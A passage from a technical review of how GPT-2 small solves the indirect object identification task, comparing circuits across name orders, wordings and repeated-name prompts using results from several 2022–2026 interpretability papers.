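Measuring the ratio for one form of prompt would require repeating the six patches from 2022 on prompts of that form alone. Wang and colleagues published their six-cell table only as an average over all 15 templates and both name orders, and none of the papers discussed below gives a version split by order or template. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the model's circuits, attention and errors.

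| What changes | What researchers compared | Ratio of position to token signal |
|---|---|---|
| Name order | Circuits traced on single prompts | Not measured for each order |
| Wording | Traced circuits and error rates | Known only as an average over templates |
| Extra mentions of a name | Logit differences and attention | Not measured |

The only check on the effect of wording is indirect. The average ratio was similar on the 43 templates of the 2025 benchmark, but individual templates could still differ.

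### Tracing the circuit for a single prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) studied order and wording together. Its new method, ACC++, traces a circuit from one run of the model on one prompt. Activation patching needs a second prompt as a source, and researchers usually average its effects over many pairs of prompts.

It explains one instance of attention at a time, such as name mover 9.9 attending from END to "Mary":

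1. Write the residual stream at END as the sum of everything that the embeddings and the earlier heads and MLPs have added to it.
2. Split each contribution along the directions that head 9.9 can read. These come from the singular value decomposition of the head's combined query and key matrix, which pairs each query direction with a key direction. One component's output along one direction is a candidate signal.
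3. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight on "Mary". Remove the candidates one by one, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates count as the signals that caused the attention.
4. Do the same for the keys, then repeat the procedure for the heads that supplied the signals, working back towards the input.

The full trace starts from the components that directly affect the logits. It produces a graph with components as nodes and signals as edges. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the average graph has 85 nodes and 154 edges.

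A trace identifies what caused the model's attention, but it doesn't measure how much of the logit difference depends on the name and how much on its position.

### GPT-2 small's circuits follow name order

Franco and colleagues built 3,000 prompts from the 15 templates of the 2022 study, 100 for each template in each name order. They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly.

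Each circuit was represented as a list of its signals, with the sending component, receiving component and direction of each. The distance between two circuits is the share of all listed signals that occur in only one of them. If two circuits have 150 signals each and share 100, there are 200 different signals in total, and the distance is 0.5. A clustering algorithm then grouped the circuits by their average distance.

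GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clusters, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts, with no clear subgroups for wording. In Pythia-160M, a language model of similar size, circuits instead formed many small clusters by wording, with little sign of a split by name order. The circuits of the larger Gemma-2 2B did not cluster cleanly by either wording or name order.

This gives some support to averaging over templates in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates, but any such differences were too small or irregular to form clusters here. Averaging over the two orders looks less safe.

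The distance used for clustering records whether a signal is present but not how strong it is, so a template could double the position signal and stay in the same cluster. All 15 wordings also join the two names with "and", so they can't show how the balance between the signals changes when the names stand in a different grammatical relation.

A small difference can also produce a clean split between clusters. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues compared a typical prompt about people working at a store with one about people commuting to a station. The circuits were very similar. The main difference was that the second prompt contains "to" twice, and one head also marks the second "to" as the one before the answer.

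The ABBA and BABA circuits in GPT-2 small also have much in common. Head 5.9, for example, receives almost the same signals in both. Across the three models, templates and orders separated more clearly when Franco and colleagues included the directions than when they compared only which components took part. This suggests that much of the variation is in the signals the components send one another.

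### Errors by wording

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with four templates. The model gave the right name 79.7% of the time, and its accuracy on each template was within four percentage points of that. The paper does not report results separately for the two name orders.

The object mattered far more than the template. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts (93%) with the object "the keys", compared with 7.5% of prompts with the other seven objects. Regenerating the prompts with other random seeds gave failure rates between 75% and 93% for "the keys".

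These failures are weak evidence about the S-inhibition heads, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any next word other than the correct name as a failure, even if IO was still more probable than S. That is probably why the overall failure rate was about 20%, when S is more probable than IO in fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. After a phrase like "gave the keys to", the model may predict a word such as "the", which would count as a failure even if the model had not confused the names. But the object can also affect the choice between names. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) traced some wrong choices to the object's influence on the S-inhibition heads.

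### What head 9.9 receives in each order

To see what separates the two clusters, Franco and colleagues chose the most typical circuit from each one. The prompts were:

- ABBA: "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to"
- BABA: "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"

The signals that each head received on the query side were summed, and the totals for the two prompts were compared using cosine similarity. For name mover 9.9, the similarity was negative on the query side and close to zero on the key side.

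They also used a language model to describe each signal in words. In the BABA prompt, four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at END. Head 9.9's query at END then matches its key at "Kelly", so it attends to that name. This agrees well with the route that Kissane and colleagues traced through 8.6 in BABA prompts.

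In the ABBA prompt, IO comes first rather than second, and the labels describe more general cues, such as a "structural or sequence-completing token". Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small uses two mechanisms, one that identifies the second item in a pair and another that relies on broader structural matching.

### Two mechanisms or one variable with two signs

A simpler possibility is that the S-inhibition heads send a single number that means "attend to the second name" when positive and "avoid the second name" when negative. BABA prompts would produce a positive value and ABBA prompts a negative one.

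The negative cosine similarity fits this account well. Suppose the signals to head 9.9 have a shared part of length g, which is the same in both orders, and a perpendicular part of length c, which reverses. Their cosine similarity is then

(g² − c²) / (g² + c²)

The similarity is negative whenever the reversing part is larger than the shared part. The shared part exists because a "proper noun" feature at END matches the same feature on IO in both prompts. If the two mechanisms were unrelated, there would be no reversing part, and we would expect the similarity to be near zero, or positive because of the shared part. A negative value therefore favours the simpler account, but it comes from only two prompts, which differ in names and wording as well as order.

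The near-zero similarity on the key side is also compatible with one variable. Because information moves only forwards in GPT-2, only the second name can carry a mark showing that it follows another name. If head 9.9 reads only whether that mark is present, a negative query lowers the second name's score, so the first name scores higher. The keys of "Kelly" and "Justin" would then differ without being opposites.

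A change in the signal's sign alone would not produce the two clusters, because the distance ignores signs, so the circuits must also differ in some other way. Some differences are unavoidable, since the marks that four heads place on "Kelly" have no counterpart on "Justin". The induction heads also find different words after S1 in the two orders. The circuits could therefore form separate clusters even if the S-inhibition heads always send the same variable.

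The labels are better evidence for two mechanisms. Franco and colleagues based them on the texts whose token pairs scored highest, where a pair's score is the product of two projections, one on the signal's query direction and one on the matching key direction. Reversing a signal reverses both directions and leaves the product unchanged, so a signal and its exact opposite would have the same top-scoring texts and should receive similar labels. The labels for the ABBA prompt differ from those for the BABA prompt, which suggests that at least some ABBA signals are not simply the BABA signals reversed.

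But one of the ABBA labels, "tokens in parallel structures that repeat or mirror a preceding element", is close to "second item in a parallel pair", and a language model could plausibly write either for the same texts. Comparing the directions themselves, including their signs, would answer the question for these two prompts.

The choice between the accounts also depends on which value is treated as zero. Any two values are opposites if zero is set at their average, so patching between ABBA and BABA prompts can always yield a single direction that switches the order. The one-dimensional position direction from 2023 is therefore compatible with either account. Choosing between them is meaningful only with a neutral baseline, such as the three-name prompts in which no name repeats.

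That baseline would also test a third possibility, in which the model favours the first name by default and the S-inhibition heads override this default in BABA prompts. Suppose we patch all four heads from three-name prompts, which removes both signals. The 2022 fit gives 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the token, so the two accounts predict these drops in the logit difference:

| Account | Drop in ABBA prompts | Drop in BABA prompts |
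|---|---|---|
| One variable with opposite signs | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Default to the first name, overridden in BABA | 1.0 | 5.6 |

Both rows have a mean of 3.3, so only results split by order can separate them. The two rows also imply very different ratios of position signal to token signal. With a default and an override, the heads would send almost no position signal in ABBA prompts, while in BABA prompts the position signal would be more than four times as strong as the token signal.

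Some evidence already favours opposite signs. Merullo and colleagues extracted the main component of head 8.10 from the weights, and it takes both positive and negative values in ordinary runs. The circuits Ge and colleagues traced suggest a mixture, because the circuit for the ABBA prompt also included a separate feature that favoured IO. Most likely, there is one shared position variable, with some additional cues in ABBA prompts.

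### How far to trust the labels

Franco and colleagues call their labels suggestive but not conclusive. To label a signal, they searched a sample of The Pile, a large collection of text and code, for the 40 passages where the signal scored highest. They then used a language model to summarise what those passages had in common.

A second language model tested the labels on a large scale. It was given 20 of these top passages mixed with 20 random ones and asked which fitted the label. For 63% of 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small, the model chose top passages more often than random ones by a statistically significant margin. The typical label was still loose, with a median recall of 85% and a median precision of 68%. This is equivalent to choosing about 17 of the 20 top passages but also about 8 of the 20 random ones.

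These scores don't apply directly to the labels in the ABBA and BABA comparison. Franco and colleagues generated those labels with a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, which they expected to write better descriptions, and did not run the full scoring procedure on them. They also used Claude to help pick out the most important paths for the diagrams.

The published examples for the signal from head 8.6 to head 9.9 come mostly from program code and mathematical notation, where "Y" follows "X" or "2" follows "1". None contains two names joined by "and". The examples are consistent with a feature that represents the second item, and they suggest that it covers more than one conjunction. But extending this from a second variable like "arr2" to a second name like "Kelly" is an inference, because the label alone doesn't show that the model treats them the same way.

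### What each signal predicts when both names repeat

Extra mentions of a name change the task. In "After John and Mary got to the office, Mary felt tired. John handed a ring to", the answer is still "Mary", but both names now occur twice. A rule that discards every repeated name would leave no answer.

The S-inhibition heads can now read from two places, S2 and the second "Mary", which we can call IO2. Let a be a head's attention weight on S2 and b its weight on IO2, as fractions of its usual weight on S2. The information at S2 steers the name movers away from "John" and from the place where "John" first stood. The information at IO2 does the same for "Mary". If both are equally strong, the head's contributions to the gap between IO and S1 are

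token signal: (a − b)T

position signal: (a − b)P

T and P are the contributions of the name and position signals in an ordinary prompt. If the head reads only from S2, each signal keeps its full strength. If it reads equally from both places, each signal cancels itself out. We would therefore expect a smaller logit difference whether the model used only names or only positions, so we can't determine which signal it uses from the size of the drop.

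A difference between the two name orders would be more informative. The token signal is the same in both orders, so it should not cause a difference on its own. A position signal can cause one if it steers away from the second name more strongly than from the first, or the reverse.

### What happens when both names repeat

In the 2022 test described earlier, adding a sentence about IO cut the mean logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, while adding one about S raised it slightly, to 3.64. Wang and colleagues observed that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second mention of IO, as the calculation above requires, but did not analyse these prompts further.

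The added mention of S mildly tests the position signal. The final "John" now has two earlier occurrences, only one of which is in the opening clause. A token signal would be unaffected, but a position signal could weaken if the earlier heads attended partly to the wrong occurrence. The result of 3.64 suggests that any weakening was small or that something else made up for it.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied 200 prompts in which IO occurs twice and 200 in which it occurs three times. The table compares the full model with a version in which they replaced everything outside the 2022 circuit with averages.

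| Mentions of IO | Full model | Isolated 2022 circuit | Circuit with the added IO routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The isolated circuit did better than the full model because isolating it removes the information that "Mary" has been repeated. The 2022 circuit includes routes from S2 to the duplicate token heads but none from IO2, because ordinary prompts have no IO2. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a signal only against "John".

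When Nainani and colleagues restored the routes from the extra mentions of IO, the logit difference fell below that of the full model. The same 26 heads were involved, and the heads that favor the correct answer when they act at S2 had the opposite effect at IO2. This supports the idea that the two repeated names send competing signals through the same components. It doesn't distinguish name signals from position signals, because each route can carry both.

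A second mention of IO lowered the logit difference by 1.4 in this study and by 2.3 in the 2022 study. Both studies added a short sentence about IO, but they used different sentences, so the wording may matter. Neither paper reports results for individual sentences.

### A possible shift in the ratio

Nainani and colleagues found that the four S-inhibition heads responded differently. In the full model, head 8.6 divided its attention about equally between S2 and IO2. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attended mostly to S2, and 8.10 also attended more to S2 than to IO2.

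This matters because 8.6 is the best candidate for a position head. The benchmark errors discussed earlier suggest that it supplies about 1.7 of a total position effect of 4.0. If its two signals cancel and the other heads are unchanged, about 58% of the position signal remains. If 8.6 also carries no token signal, the token signal is unaffected, and the ratio of position to token signal falls from 2.3 to about 1.3.

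The same assumptions predict a logit difference of about 2.6 with two mentions of IO. The measured value is 2.12, so the other heads probably lose some of their effect too. The estimate also assumes that head 8.6 carries only position, which is uncertain. If it carried both signals in the usual proportion, the ratio would hardly change. Repeating the six patches on prompts with doubled names would show whether the token signal becomes relatively more important.

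### The effect of name order with doubled names

Nainani and colleagues also found that, on prompts that mention IO twice, the model did better when IO was the first name in the opening clause. A token signal alone would not predict this. A position signal would predict it if it steered the model away from the second name more strongly than from the first, but a general preference for the first name would predict it too.

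Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model selects between the repeated names at previous token head 2.2, which attends much more strongly to whichever name comes first. The direction of the effect is puzzling, though. Head 2.2 helps the induction heads detect that a name has occurred before, so attending more to the first name should strengthen the signal against IO when IO comes first, and the model should do worse. Nainani and colleagues leave a detailed study of this mechanism to later work.

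### When the second mention is incidental

The second mention of IO does much less harm when it is part of a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". An informal test in 2026 compared 128 such prompts with matched versions that used an unrelated name for the park, such as "Cedar Park". When the park had IO's name, the mean logit difference was only 0.23 lower, and IO was more probable than S in 94.5% of prompts, compared with 95.4% for the matched versions.

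The duplicate token heads still detected the repetition. Their attention from the "Mary" in "Mary Park" to the first "Mary" averaged more than 0.5. But the S-inhibition heads still attended mainly to S2, although two of them shifted some attention to the park.

In the notation above, b stayed small, so neither signal against "Mary" had much effect. Detecting a repeated name is therefore not enough to suppress it, since the S-inhibition heads must also read from where the repetition occurs. The test included no patching, so we can't tell from it whether the small remaining drop came from the name or its position.
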